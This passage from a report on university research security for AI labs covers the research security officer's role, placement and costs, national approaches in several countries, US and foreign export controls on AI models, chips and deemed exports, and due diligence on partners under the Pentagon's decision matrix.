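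Federal law also requires some narrower posts. A university with classified contracts needs a facility security officer, and a university that applies for licences under the arms-export rules needs an "empowered official" to sign the applications. One person can hold several of these titles. This saves money, but someone trained in safes and security clearances may then have to advise on a shared code repository.

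### The work in a normal week

At Penn State, an assistant vice president for research oversees the research security programme and works alongside a director of export compliance. In July 2026, the two of them and university leaders answered questions from more than 600 researchers and staff, according to Penn State's *Town hall discusses research security, global collaboration in a shifting world* (2026). The office wants at least three weeks' notice from researchers who plan to work remotely from abroad, so it can check what data and software they will carry. Andrew Read, the senior vice president for research, warned that old relationships can also become a problem, for example when a former student takes a job at a foreign institution that is now under scrutiny.

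An officer's week might go like this. On Monday a doctoral student asks to work abroad for a month, and the officer learns that the student's laptop holds a sponsor's drone footage. The student can go, but with a clean laptop and no remote access to the footage. On Tuesday a grant application is due at an agency that requires training completed within the previous 12 months, and one professor took the course 13 months ago. The professor takes a short version that afternoon, which lasts about an hour.

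On Wednesday an AI lab asks about a partner whose name resembles one on a restricted-party list, and the officer sends the question to the export-control specialist. A committee meeting takes up much of Thursday. On Friday a funding agency changes its rules, and the officer has to work out which of several hundred grants the change affects. Only the Monday and Wednesday cases require a judgement about what the university could lose. The rest is administration, and as the number of rules grows, it can easily leave too little time for such judgements.

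Universities divide the work differently, but the following would suit a large one.

| Task | The officer's part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Training records and programme certification | Leads | The senior official who signs for the university |
| First review of a foreign partner or visitor | Leads | The officer, or the vice president for research in hard cases |
| Contact with funding agencies on security questions | Leads | The officer |
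| Whether a project needs an export licence | Gathers the facts | The export-control director |
| Accounts and servers | Advises | The head of information security, with the lab |
| Response to a hidden foreign post | Passes on the concern | The research integrity office |
| When to publish | Advises | The researchers, within the terms of their contract |

### Adviser or gatekeeper

A university must first decide whether the officer can stop a project or only advise against it. Researchers are more likely to bring a half-formed idea to someone who cannot block it, and they usually understand the work better than the officer does. But a professor with a large grant offer and a close deadline has a strong reason to ignore advice, and the dean may want the money too. The arms-export rules address this by giving the empowered official independent authority to refuse to sign an application without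 being punished for it.

An officer with a general veto will tend to refuse collaborations over time, because people will blame the officer for approving one that leads to a leak but not for blocking a good one. It is better to let the officer pause a project for a fixed period, perhaps ten working days, after which the vice president for research decides and gives reasons in writing. The pause is long enough to check a partner, and having to give written reasons makes it harder for the vice president to dismiss the officer's concerns without thinking.

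### Where the post sits

Penn State puts its programme under the vice president for research, where the officer is likely to hear about projects early. Read described the office's role as helping researchers deal with federal requirements while staying competitive. But a research office also exists to bring in grants, so the officer's boss may prefer not to hear objections.

The Office of Ethics and Compliance leads research security at the University of Southern California (USC). USC's *Research Security* describes a council, chaired by that office, with members from cybersecurity, export control, research administration, international engagement, the legal office and the schools. A compliance office is more independent of the people seeking grants. But academics tend to deal with it when they have to complete a form or answer an accusation, and may not think of going there to try out an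 idea.

A third option is the university's security or technology department. Its staff know how to handle a break-in and can see unusual network traffic, but they are less likely to know why a computer science professor would want a co-author in Shanghai, and may see only the risk. An AI lab's most important decisions come before the project starts, so the research office is probably the best place for the officer, provided they can take a disagreement directly to the university's lawyers or president.

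Whichever office the research security officer works in, researchers may stop asking the officer for advice if the officer also reports them. A professor might discover that an old disclosure form left out a summer job at a Chinese university. Asking the officer how to correct the form is right, but it also alerts the university. The officer cannot promise to keep the conversation private. For instance, a university that learns someone on a Pentagon project belongs to a malign foreign talent recruitment program must notify the Pentagon within five days, according to COGR.

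The university can make researchers more willing to talk to the officer by publishing a list of what the officer must pass on, so that they know this beforehand. It can also give investigations to a different office and be more lenient with researchers who promptly disclose a tie they had left out than with those whose tie somebody else uncovers. Some researchers will still keep quiet, so an officer who receives very few questions should not assume that the labs have no problems.

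### One officer or a committee

USC's council meets every quarter, and a separate working group on cybersecurity meets regularly. A committee can settle who pays for a secure server because the people who control the budgets sit on it. It also continues when one member leaves. But a visiting researcher may arrive long before the next meeting, and when every office is responsible, each member may expect another to act.

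BakerHostetler recommends that one person own the certification and have authority across offices. The firm is less sure whether that person should also sign it. A false certification can bring liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises people and organisations that knowingly make false claims for federal money. An officer who signs for cybersecurity in 40 departments is vouching for work that other people did. It makes more sense for each office to sign for its own part, for a senior official to sign for the university, and for the officer to keep the evidence. The committee can then set policy while the officer handles daily cases.

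### Clearance and knowledge of AI

A security clearance lets the officer attend classified briefings, which may be the only source of specific information about a threat. But the officer cannot tell the professor what was discussed. "There is a concern about this partner, but I can't explain it" is weak advice, and a professor may reasonably resent it. Clearances also need a government sponsor and generally go only to citizens, which narrows the choice of candidates in a field as international as AI. For most university AI labs, an officer who can forward a public warning, such as MI5's alert about a Chinese funder, will often be more useful than one who holds classified information they cannot share. A university with classified contracts already has a cleared facility security officer, who can be asked to attend the briefings.

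A research security officer for an AI lab needs knowledge of AI more than a security clearance. An officer who doesn't know what model weights are may treat a proposal for tracking antelopes from a drone as ordinary ecology and miss the security risk. An officer who has learnt only that AI is sensitive may send every project that uses a neural network for review. At many universities that would include much of the medical school's research, and the few risky projects would wait in the same queue as the harmless ones.

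The officer doesn't need to know how to train a model, but should be able to ask what data the lab trained it on, who can copy the weights, what the lab plans to release, and what a thief would gain beyond what is released. An AI expert could judge the answers better, but universities would have to compete with technology companies to hire one. Paying a faculty member to advise on difficult cases for a few hours a month would cost less. That adviser should come from outside the project and should not be a rival who would want it delayed.

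### Staff and cost

The main published cost figures come from a 2022 COGR survey that asked universities what they expected to spend on meeting the new federal disclosure rules. The average projected first-year cost ranged from more than $100,000 at smaller institutions to more than $400,000 at medium-sized and large ones, with a national total above $50 million. These are forecasts by the institutions that would have to pay, collected by an association that represents them. They also cover only disclosure, which leaves out most of what the 2024 guidelines require. They give a reasonable sense of scale, but a university could not base a budget on them.

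Staff are likely to be the largest continuing cost. If an officer, an export-control specialist and an analyst each cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the team costs $450,000. That is 0.9 percent of federal research income at a university just above the $50 million threshold, and less than 0.05 percent at one with $1 billion. The larger university would need more people, but not 20 times as many. The cost therefore takes the largest share of research income at universities near the threshold, which are also the least likely to have export-control staff already.

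US universities recover general administrative costs, including these salaries, through a percentage added to each grant rather than by charging them directly. Since 1991 the government has capped the administrative part of that percentage at 26 percent, so a university already at the cap has to pay for a new officer from other income, such as tuition. Under the guidelines, agencies should keep the burden low and offer technical help, particularly to institutions with fewer resources, but the guidelines provide no money for posts.

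The work is also growing. Read told the Penn State meeting that federal regulations and policies on research security had increased by 172 percent in a decade. The hours of work may not have grown at the same rate, since one rule may take much longer to handle than another, but someone has to read each new rule and decide whether it applies.

### SECURE and the demand to suspend it

The main federal help is a shared service. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress ordered the creation of a national organisation to advise on research security. Science|Business' *US moves forward with plan for national research security centre* (2024) describes it as a kind of one-stop shop for universities and small businesses. NSF made the awards in July 2024 under the name SECURE (Safeguarding the Entire Community of the U.S. Research Ecosystem). The University of Washington received $50 million over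 five years to lead the SECURE Center, and Texas A&M University received $17 million for a companion programme, SECURE Analytics (Pistorius, 2024).

The SECURE centre works through regional branches. NSF describes a platform where universities, nonprofits and businesses can share questions and information about security. SECURE published the one-hour version of the federal training, and USC built its own course from SECURE's material. An officer working alone at a small university can use the same material instead of writing a course. SECURE does not decide whether a particular partnership should go ahead, so the officer still has to decide that.

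In March 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, which had counted the 1,400 joint papers, asked NSF to pause SECURE's funding and investigate both universities running it. The committee's *Moolenaar Demands the National Science Foundation Suspend Award Funding for Texas A&M* (2026) lists five publications from 2023 to 2025 with Chinese partners that the committee links to China's military. One was a University of Washington paper written with the blacklisted Beihang University on deep learning and data fusion. Another was a Texas A&M paper written with the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology on GPS data.

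Moolenaar argues that universities with such partners should not design the system for judging partners. His argument has some force on credibility, because when an officer tells a professor to avoid Beihang, the professor can point out that SECURE's host worked with it. The papers are weaker evidence that SECURE gives bad advice. The list does not establish that anyone on the SECURE team approved the collaborations, and almost any American university large enough to run a national centre will have a few such papers among its thousands of publications. A government office would not have the same problem, but researchers might be slower to confide in it.

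The letter gave NSF until 31 March to reply. Besides the pause, it asked whether NSF would ban the use of its awards for research with any organisation on a public US government entity list, according to Fox News' *'Serious concerns'*. NSF said it would answer the committee directly. The University of Washington defended SECURE, saying it helps universities without prescribing what they do, and said the university's own precautions went beyond SECURE's recommendations. The letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) also suggested turning the centre into a national research security centre instead of closing it. NSF does not appear to have announced a suspension.

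### How other countries assign the work

Canada pays its universities directly for this work. Its 2022 budget set aside C$125 million over five years, and C$25 million a year after that, to help universities identify and manage security risks in research. Universities receive the money through the Research Support Fund, which helps cover the indirect costs of research, and can spend it on staff. The budget also paid for a Research Security Centre in the public safety ministry, whose advisers universities can consult. SECURE costs about $13 million a year and serves a much larger research system, but the money goes to shared services instead of posts. The Canadian method is more likely to give researchers someone they can meet on campus, although each university has to find and train that person.

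The United Kingdom has no law that requires a research security officer. In its guidance, Universities UK, which represents vice-chancellors, asks each university to make a senior leader responsible for security risks in international work. The daily tasks often fall to research offices and export-control managers. They can consult the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team about particular partnerships, but the university makes the decision. This can work well when a question reaches the right office. But the Alan Turing Institute's study of British AI research found that individual researchers often had to judge the risks themselves, so many questions may never reach those offices.

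The Netherlands calls research security "knowledge security". Its 2022 national guidelines recommend that each university make a member of its executive board responsible for it, a more senior level than most American posts. That year the government also opened a single contact point through which universities can put questions to several ministries. A Dutch adviser with a question about a foreign partner can get advice in one government reply, though the university still has to make the decision. An American officer, by contrast, may have to reconcile the rules of five agencies.

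Under Australia's guidelines, which universities and government agencies wrote together, each university should have an "accountable authority" for the risk of foreign interference, either a senior executive or a committee. The guidelines are voluntary, but a separate 2020 law lets the foreign minister cancel certain agreements between public universities and foreign governments, or with foreign universities that lack autonomy from their governments. A university can therefore lose a partnership it approved after careful review, so its staff have to check whether the law covers an agreement before a lab starts to depend on it.

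## Deciding whether AI work is under export control

Export-control law restricts sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. US law also restricts sharing some of that knowledge with foreign nationals inside the United States. Most university AI work falls outside these rules, but a wilful breach can lead to up to 20 years in prison. The research security officer should be able to spot work that may be covered and refer it to the university's export-control director, who decides whether it is.

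Two sets of US rules matter most. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use items and most other things made in the United States.

### The order of the questions

A single project can contain both controlled and uncontrolled items, so the lab should ask these questions separately about each dataset, program, set of weights and piece of equipment:

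1. Has someone already published it, with no limit on who may have it or pass it on? If so, it is generally outside both sets of rules.
2. Did it come out of fundamental research that the lab intends to publish, with no restriction on publication or on the nationality of the team? If so, it is also outside them.
3. If neither applies, is it on the State Department's list of military items? If so, ITAR applies, and nearly every foreign recipient needs a licence or a specific exemption.
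4. If it is not military, which entry on the Commerce Department's list describes it? An item that fits no entry gets the default label "EAR99" and seldom needs a licence.
5. Who will receive it, in which country and for what purpose? The answer decides whether a listed item needs a licence, and it can create a need for one even if the item is EAR99.

People often start with the last question, the student's nationality, because it is the easiest to answer. A lab that does this may exclude a Chinese student from work that is legally open to everyone.

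### What counts as published

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the EAR, software or technology posted on a public website counts as published and is therefore outside the EAR. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to a co-author, reviewer or conference organiser also counts as published, provided that the lab intends to make it public if the paper is accepted. On that condition, a student may email a draft and its code to a co-author in Shanghai before the paper appears. What a professor teaches in a regular catalogue course is also outside the EAR.

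An item counts as published only if the public is free to pass it on. If a lab releases model weights only to people who promise not to share them, it should not assume that the weights are published. Some encryption software stays under export control even after publication.

### The legal test for fundamental research

The EAR take their definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open research, and add the condition that the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The ITAR have a similar exclusion, but only for research at accredited US universities.

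LBNL, a national laboratory in California, gives its staff a short version of the test. The work must be fundamental research, the researchers must intend to publish, and they must have accepted no limits on publication or on who may take part. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

The exclusion still applies if a sponsor reads a paper before publication to look for patentable inventions, provided this causes only a temporary delay, or to check that the paper does not reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. If the sponsor can refuse permission to publish, the exclusion no longer covers the results. A ban on foreign team members has the same effect. A non-disclosure agreement accompanying the research contract can also contain such a restriction, so COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025)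 advises universities to check both. If the restriction later expires or the sponsor drops it, the results can qualify again.

A lab can also lose the exclusion by choice, because results become subject to the EAR once researchers decide to keep them restricted or proprietary. If a lab publishes a paper on a new model but keeps the weights private to start a company, the paper remains outside the EAR. The weights no longer qualify as fundamental research, so the lab must work out which entry, if any, covers them.

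Passing the test settles only the export question. The Pentagon's Section 1286 funding ban applies even if every result is publishable. According to Mondaq, a bill introduced in September 2025 would extend a similar ban to all federal research money. Sanctions on countries such as Iran are also separate and can restrict joint work.

### Controlled inputs and equipment

The exclusion covers the research results, but not controlled technology given to the researchers for the work. Without that limit, a company could remove the design of a missile sensor from export control by giving it to a university for a publishable study.

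A partner's confidential technology therefore keeps the export-control status it had before it reached the campus, and so does equipment. COGR notes that the exclusion does not apply to prototypes and other physical products, even if the lab built them during fundamental research. A professor who publishes a paper about a new thermal camera may still need a licence to ship the camera to a colleague in Beijing.

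A sponsor may call information sensitive even when it is not controlled. In the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A drone's pictures of a field usually contain information about the field, while calibration files and test results may reveal how to build or operate the camera. The lab should ask the sponsor in writing which files are controlled and under which entry, because the lab often lacks the sponsor's knowledge of the equipment.

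### Military or dual-use, and under which entry

The export-control director normally checks the military list first, since an item that only the State Department controls is outside the EAR. Software written to guide a missile is likely to be on that list, but a general vision model is not a military item just because an army could adapt it. ITAR also controls "defense services", which include helping a foreign person to design or use a military item, so a researcher can need permission even when using only public material.

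Each entry on the Commerce Department's control list has a short code. The first digit gives the field, such as 3 for electronics, 4 for computers or 6 for sensors. The letter gives the kind of item, such as A for equipment, D for software or E for technology. For example, 6A003 covers certain cameras, and 6E001 covers the technology for developing them.

Entries can be very narrow, and an officer who reads only an entry's title will often think it covers more than it does. In January 2020 BIS placed a temporary control on some software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. The entry applied only to software that combined several features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object and a neural network that learned from them. It did not cover a tracking program without that interface.

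If the answer is unclear, the university can ask BIS to classify the item, or ask the State Department whether the item is military. These requests take time, so the lab should make them before it hires students for the project.

Even an EAR99 item may need a licence if the recipient is on a restricted-party list or the item is meant for certain weapons or military-intelligence uses. These checks apply only to items subject to the EAR, so a listed university may still read a published paper.

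### Deemed exports

Suppose a lab in Ohio has a company's controlled design files for a thermal camera. A doctoral student from India sees the design on a colleague's screen and asks how it works. The colleague may have made a deemed export to India, even though no file has left Ohio, because BIS counts letting a foreign person see controlled technology, or explaining it to them aloud, as a release. The lab needs a licence if it would have needed one to send the same technology to India.

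The rule does not apply to US citizens, green-card holders or certain refugees, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can see the design without a licence. For everyone else, the EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, while ITAR count every citizenship the person holds or has ever held. A student who left Iran and became Canadian is therefore Canadian under the EAR, but both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR.

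Deemed exports cover technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not object code, the form a computer runs. Letting a foreign student use a controlled program may therefore need no licence, while showing the student how it works may need one. Similarly, a foreign student can usually operate a controlled machine in the lab as long as this reveals no controlled technology.

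Under the EAR, storing unclassified technology on a foreign server is not an export if the lab encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Giving a foreign colleague the password can still count as giving them the file.

### The Roth case

The standard example of getting this wrong is the case of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist and emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee. He worked on a US Air Force project to control the flight of military drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. The project's technical data were under ITAR, and Roth gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to the data without a licence. In 2006 he also took project material on a trip to China, after the university's export-control officer had warned that it was controlled.

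A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge imposed a four-year prison sentence in 2009. On appeal, in *United States v. Roth* (2011), the defence argued that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew the data were on the military list. The court upheld the conviction, ruling that it was enough for Roth to have known the conduct was unlawful.

Roth was a professor working with graduate students on an ordinary funded project, and prosecutors did not need to show that China or Iran gained anything. But he had received a direct warning, so the case is little guide to how courts would treat an honest mistake. It does show that research does not count as fundamental just because it happens on a campus, and that a professor cannot safely overrule the export-control office.

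### Model weights: from the 2025 rule to now

Model weights briefly seemed likely to get their own export control. BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models and required a licence to send them to any country.

The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, or individual computer calculations. A university cluster of 100 processors, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 79 years to reach that number. Published weights were exempt, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). So were private models built on published weights, if the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. When BIS issued the rule, it thought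 no existing model met the conditions.

BIS (2025) gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month, under the Trump administration, it announced that it would not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, so a university lawyer checking them in August 2026 would still have found a control on weights. BIS removed the control in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removed entry 4E091 and a linked rule on weights produced abroad with US chips.

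Model weights therefore have no entry of their own today. Unpublished weights can still be subject to the EAR, and they can fall under another entry if they contain technology covered by that entry. For example, weights trained to run a controlled sensor need closer review than weights trained to find antelopes.

### When the government acts by letter

A lab can lose access to a model even when no published entry covers it. BIS can tell a company in an "is-informed" letter that certain exports now need a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic one covering its Fable and Mythos AI models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers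 could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) that users in allied countries lost access without warning. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

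The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In the order, BIS assumed the opposite, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. BIS had never before required a worldwide licence on these grounds. The main question remains open because the order was so short-lived. Such letters are not public, so an export-control director cannot look them up.

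In practice, a lab does not need an export licence to let a Chinese student use a commercial model through its ordinary website, if the company allows it. But a lab whose experiments depend on one closed model could suddenly lose access to it, and can easily keep a downloaded open-weight model as a substitute.

### Advanced chips and remote use of a cluster

The rules on processors are much stricter. Sending an advanced AI chip to China requires a licence, and so does sending one anywhere else to an organisation headquartered in China, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In January 2026 BIS began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But the conditions include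 independent testing of every shipment, which few universities would go through to lend a partner one server.

The November 2026 rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. An exception covers recipients headquartered in the United States, but the exporter must file monthly reports. An American university could probably use the exception to send a server containing these chips to its own campus in Singapore, but could not use it to give the same server to a Singaporean university. Following a presidential order, the rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for artificial intelligence, so an officer who searches the text for "AI" may miss the relevant parts.

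Remote use is harder to classify because the chip does not move. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. Chinese companies could therefore rent time on chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy.

The new rule closes much of that gap. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips they know are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to organisations headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure based on the chips' rated speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates this as 758 Nvidia H100 processors. Linked sites count together, and a foreign data centre that starts providing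 this much computing later also needs a licence.

According to the same analysis, the rule's text does not cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore train a model on a campus cluster in Texas without coming under this rule, and so can a co-author who logs in from Beijing. But if the co-author can open a folder of controlled source code on the cluster, the lab may have exported the code. American researchers are also barred from supporting certain foreign military-intelligence work, whatever equipment they use.

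Even a small cluster abroad needs more care. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already required a licence if an organisation from an embargoed country was the main remote user of the chips. According to Holland & Knight, that means using more than half of the computing. This test does not depend on the 12 million threshold. Suppose a university in Singapore buys 64 advanced chips and gives a Chinese university two-thirds of the time on them. The cluster is far below the new threshold, but it could still require a licence under the 2023 rule.

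Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of the older rule contestable. The November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change. For now, a university with a shared cluster abroad should keep a record of who uses it and for how long.

### Email and conversation under UK and EU rules

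British and European export controls depend mainly on whether technology crosses a border. In the UK, the Export Control Act 2002 and the Export Control Order 2008 cover listed technology that a researcher shares with someone overseas by email, shared drive or video call, or takes abroad on a laptop. A breach is a criminal offence, as Mondaq notes.

Explaining the same technology to a foreign student in a British lab usually needs no licence. The main exception is when the speaker knows or has reason to suspect that the technology is for weapons of mass destruction. The British government instead uses the Academic Technology Approval Scheme to check many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they arrive. British universities therefore rely more on a decision made before the student gets a visa, whereas American universities have to consider each release to a student.

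The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 also treats emailing listed technology to someone outside the Union as an export. Making it available online to people outside the Union or describing it to them over the telephone counts too. Separate rules on technical assistance can cover help given in person, including help to a non-EU resident on a short visit. These rules apply mainly if the help concerns listed items and the provider knows, or the authorities have warned, that it is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an embargoed country.

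The research exemption is narrower in Europe than in the United States. Both UK and EU rules exempt "basic scientific research", which means work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim. A wildlife tracker has a practical aim, so a lab in Delft could not easily rely on this exemption. Another exemption covers information in the public domain, but the lab could use it only once the work is public. The lab would need an exemption only if its technology were on the control list, and an ordinary vision model is not.

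### Chinese export rules

A joint project can also fall under the partner country's export controls. China keeps a catalogue of prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need a licence. In August 2020 it added several AI items, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendations based on data analysis. China's technology export regulations cover transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so they can apply to a research partnership as well as a sale.

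Technology outside the catalogue is freely exportable, but the exporter still has to register the contract. An American lab that expects training code from a partner in Shanghai should ask whether the catalogue covers the code and who will handle the licence or registration. If the partner later needs a licence and cannot get one, the lab could be unable to finish the project. The two sides can reduce this risk by building on published code and agreeing at the start what each will do if its government refuses permission.

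China's Export Control Law of 2020 also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners, so a transfer can require Chinese permission even if nothing crosses a border. A Chinese student in an American lab could therefore be subject to both countries' export controls, but the lab's export-control director can advise only on the American rules.

### One student, three projects

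Suppose a doctoral student from China, without a green card, wants to fine-tune an open vision model at an American university. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a trained model to a particular task. The student will do all the work on campus.

In the first version, the student uses a published starting model and public images. The lab will publish the paper, code and weights, so the results are fundamental research. The student therefore needs no licence and can share the work with colleagues in China. The student's nationality doesn't matter, because the lab has its answer by the second question.

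In the second version, everything is the same except that a company pays for the work and can block publication. The company's right to block publication removes the exclusion for the results, which become subject to the EAR. The lab then has to classify the results to find out whether the student needs a licence. If the model counts cars in a car park, it probably fits no entry on the control list, and the student can work on it without a licence as long as no restricted party or prohibited use is involved. If the company wants a model tied to a controlled sensor, the student may need a licence.

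The easiest solution is to change the clause before anyone signs. If the company accepts a short review for patents and its own confidential information, the results can qualify as fundamental research again. The university's contracts office may know nothing about export control and the professor may never read the clause, so the officer should see such contracts in time to change them.

In the third version, the lab is free to publish, but a partner supplies controlled technical data about a drone's sensor. The results may still be fundamental research, but the supplied data are not, and showing them to the student would be a deemed export to China. The university can apply for a licence if the data are under the EAR. An application under ITAR would almost certainly fail, because US policy is to refuse military exports to China.

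| Version | The fact that matters | Are the results under the EAR? | Can the student do the work without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, open publication | No restrictions | No | Yes |
| Sponsor can block publication | The publication clause | Yes | Usually, if the model fits no entry |
| Controlled sensor data | The input | Perhaps not, if the lab is free to publish | Not with the controlled data |

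The student in the third version may not have to leave the project. The student could develop the method on public footage while someone legally permitted to see the sensor data runs the final training. The lab would need to keep the data in a separate folder and out of group meetings, and check whether the finished weights or error reports reveal anything controlled before the student sees them.

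## Checking partners, funders and visitors

A project can pass every export-control test and still be unwise, or lose its funding, because of who the partner is. Universities therefore carry out due diligence, checking partners, funders and visitors before work starts. The officer finds out who the other party really is and who is paying, searches government lists, and considers what the work could be used for. The officer then approves the project, adds conditions or refuses it.

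### A check from start to finish

Suppose a company in Singapore offers an AI lab $400,000 to improve its wildlife tracker so that it can follow several herds at once in poor light. The company also wants to send an engineer to the lab for a year.

The research security officer first asks for the company's registered name in its original script, its registration number and the names of its owners. Many company registers are public, so checking these details may take only an hour. In this case, the register shows that a holding company in Shenzhen owns most of the shares, so the officer has to check that company as well.

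Next the officer asks where the money comes from. If a small company with few customers can spend $400,000 on antelopes, it probably has a backer. The officer can ask the company to name the original source of the money in writing and to promise in the contract to report any change. The company could still lie, and a university may be unable to detect a front such as the institute in MI5's 2026 alert. But a false written statement at least gives the university grounds to end the contract.

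The officer then searches the lists for the company, its parent, its owners, the engineer and the engineer's recent employers. The US Commerce Department's free Consolidated Screening List combines many export-control and sanctions lists, and its search tool can match similar spellings. It does not include the Section 1286 list, so the officer searches that separately. If a Chinese university is on none of these lists, the officer can check the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's China Defence Universities Tracker, which describes universities' military links.

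Even if the searches find nothing, the officer has to ask what the company will do with the tracker. Following several groups in the dark is useful to ecologists, but also to border guards and armies. The company should be able to say who its customers are and why they need this feature. The officer also asks the lab what the engineer would be able to see. The engineer needs the tracker's code but not the folder that holds another sponsor's drone footage.

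If the company gives good answers, the officer can approve the project. If doubt remains about the use, the lab could work only with public footage, publish everything and give the engineer an account limited to this project. The university should refuse if the company will not say who is paying, because no precaution the lab takes would solve that problem. In each case the officer should record the reasons and the date of the searches, since the lists change.

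Research security officers should ask every partner and visitor the same questions. An officer who looks closely only at people with Chinese names would miss a risky funder with a Singaporean address, and could break discrimination law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called on funding agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination (*Research Security*, 2026).

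### Where checks go wrong

A search for a correctly spelled name can miss a listed institution because the list itself may misspell it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (the Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War) spells Xi'an Jiaotong University as "Xi'an Jiatong" and Hangzhou Dianzi University as "Hangzhao Dianzi". An officer who searches for the exact correct names will find neither. Searching in Chinese finds both but can miss others. The list gives the Harbin Institute of Technology in traditional characters, which mainland China rarely uses, and has the words for "institution code" where the Air Force Command College's Chinese name should be.

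Other entries can produce false matches. The list gives "Xi'an University of Technology" as another name for Xi'an Technological University, but a separate university in the same city uses that name. It also gives "SUT" as an abbreviation for Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, but Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne uses the same initials. Before acting on a match, the officer should confirm it using the address and the name in the original script.

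An institution can also appear under more than one name. Older papers use Beihang University's former name, the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. A Chinese military university for information engineering also appears on the list as the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, a name that doesn't show its link to the army.

The Pentagon sometimes lists only part of a university. It lists Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, but not Tsinghua itself, and it lists one defence laboratory at Shenzhen University. The Chinese Academy of Sciences appears with "select affiliates", which include its Institute of Computing Technology and its Shenyang Institute of Automation. The academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, a large AI centre, is not named. It is unclear whether listing the parent covers it, so a university would need to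 ask the Pentagon.

Old ties can look current because researchers leave former posts on their web pages. Papers can also suggest false ties. Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026) says a paper should list Northwestern as the institution of a student who did the work there and then moved abroad. If the paper instead lists a new employer that is on a prohibited list, a reviewer may think the American professor worked with that employer.

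### The Pentagon's decision matrix

The Pentagon has the most detailed American rules for judging a researcher's ties. On 9 March 2026 it issued a new version of its decision matrix, a table that its funding offices use to review fundamental research proposals they have selected for a possible award. They apply it to covered individuals, the researchers who contribute significantly to a project (Department of War, 2026). For each of four factors, the result is prohibited, mitigation required or no mitigation needed. Mitigation means conditions that reduce the risk, such as reporting foreign travel.

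| Factor | Prohibited | Mitigation required, if within the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Talent programmes | The researcher is now in a malign foreign talent recruitment program | The researcher was in one, or a co-author is in one |
| Funding | Nothing | The researcher received money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | A patent from US-funded work was filed first in a country of concern or for an organisation connected to one, or filed first elsewhere abroad and left out of the proposal; or the researcher shares a patent with someone at a listed organisation |
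| Listed organisations | The project involves active collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees, or pays them | The researcher held a post at a listed organisation, or a co-author is affiliated with one |

A researcher can lose an award over something they are doing now or plan to do in the project, such as working with a listed partner they could still drop from the proposal. Past ties, such as a paper published three years ago, can't be undone and lead to conditions instead.

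The funding factor covers money from foreign entities of concern, which include any organisation under the jurisdiction of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, whether or not it is on a list. The matrix sets no minimum amount, so even a small research gift from an unlisted Chinese company requires mitigation. According to Northwestern, the Pentagon also counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China.

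For the fourth factor, the Pentagon uses thirteen "Prohibited Entity Lists". The previous version used four, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026). The thirteen are:

- the Pentagon's Section 1286 list of foreign research institutions and its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies;
- the Treasury's main sanctions list and its list of Chinese military-industrial companies;
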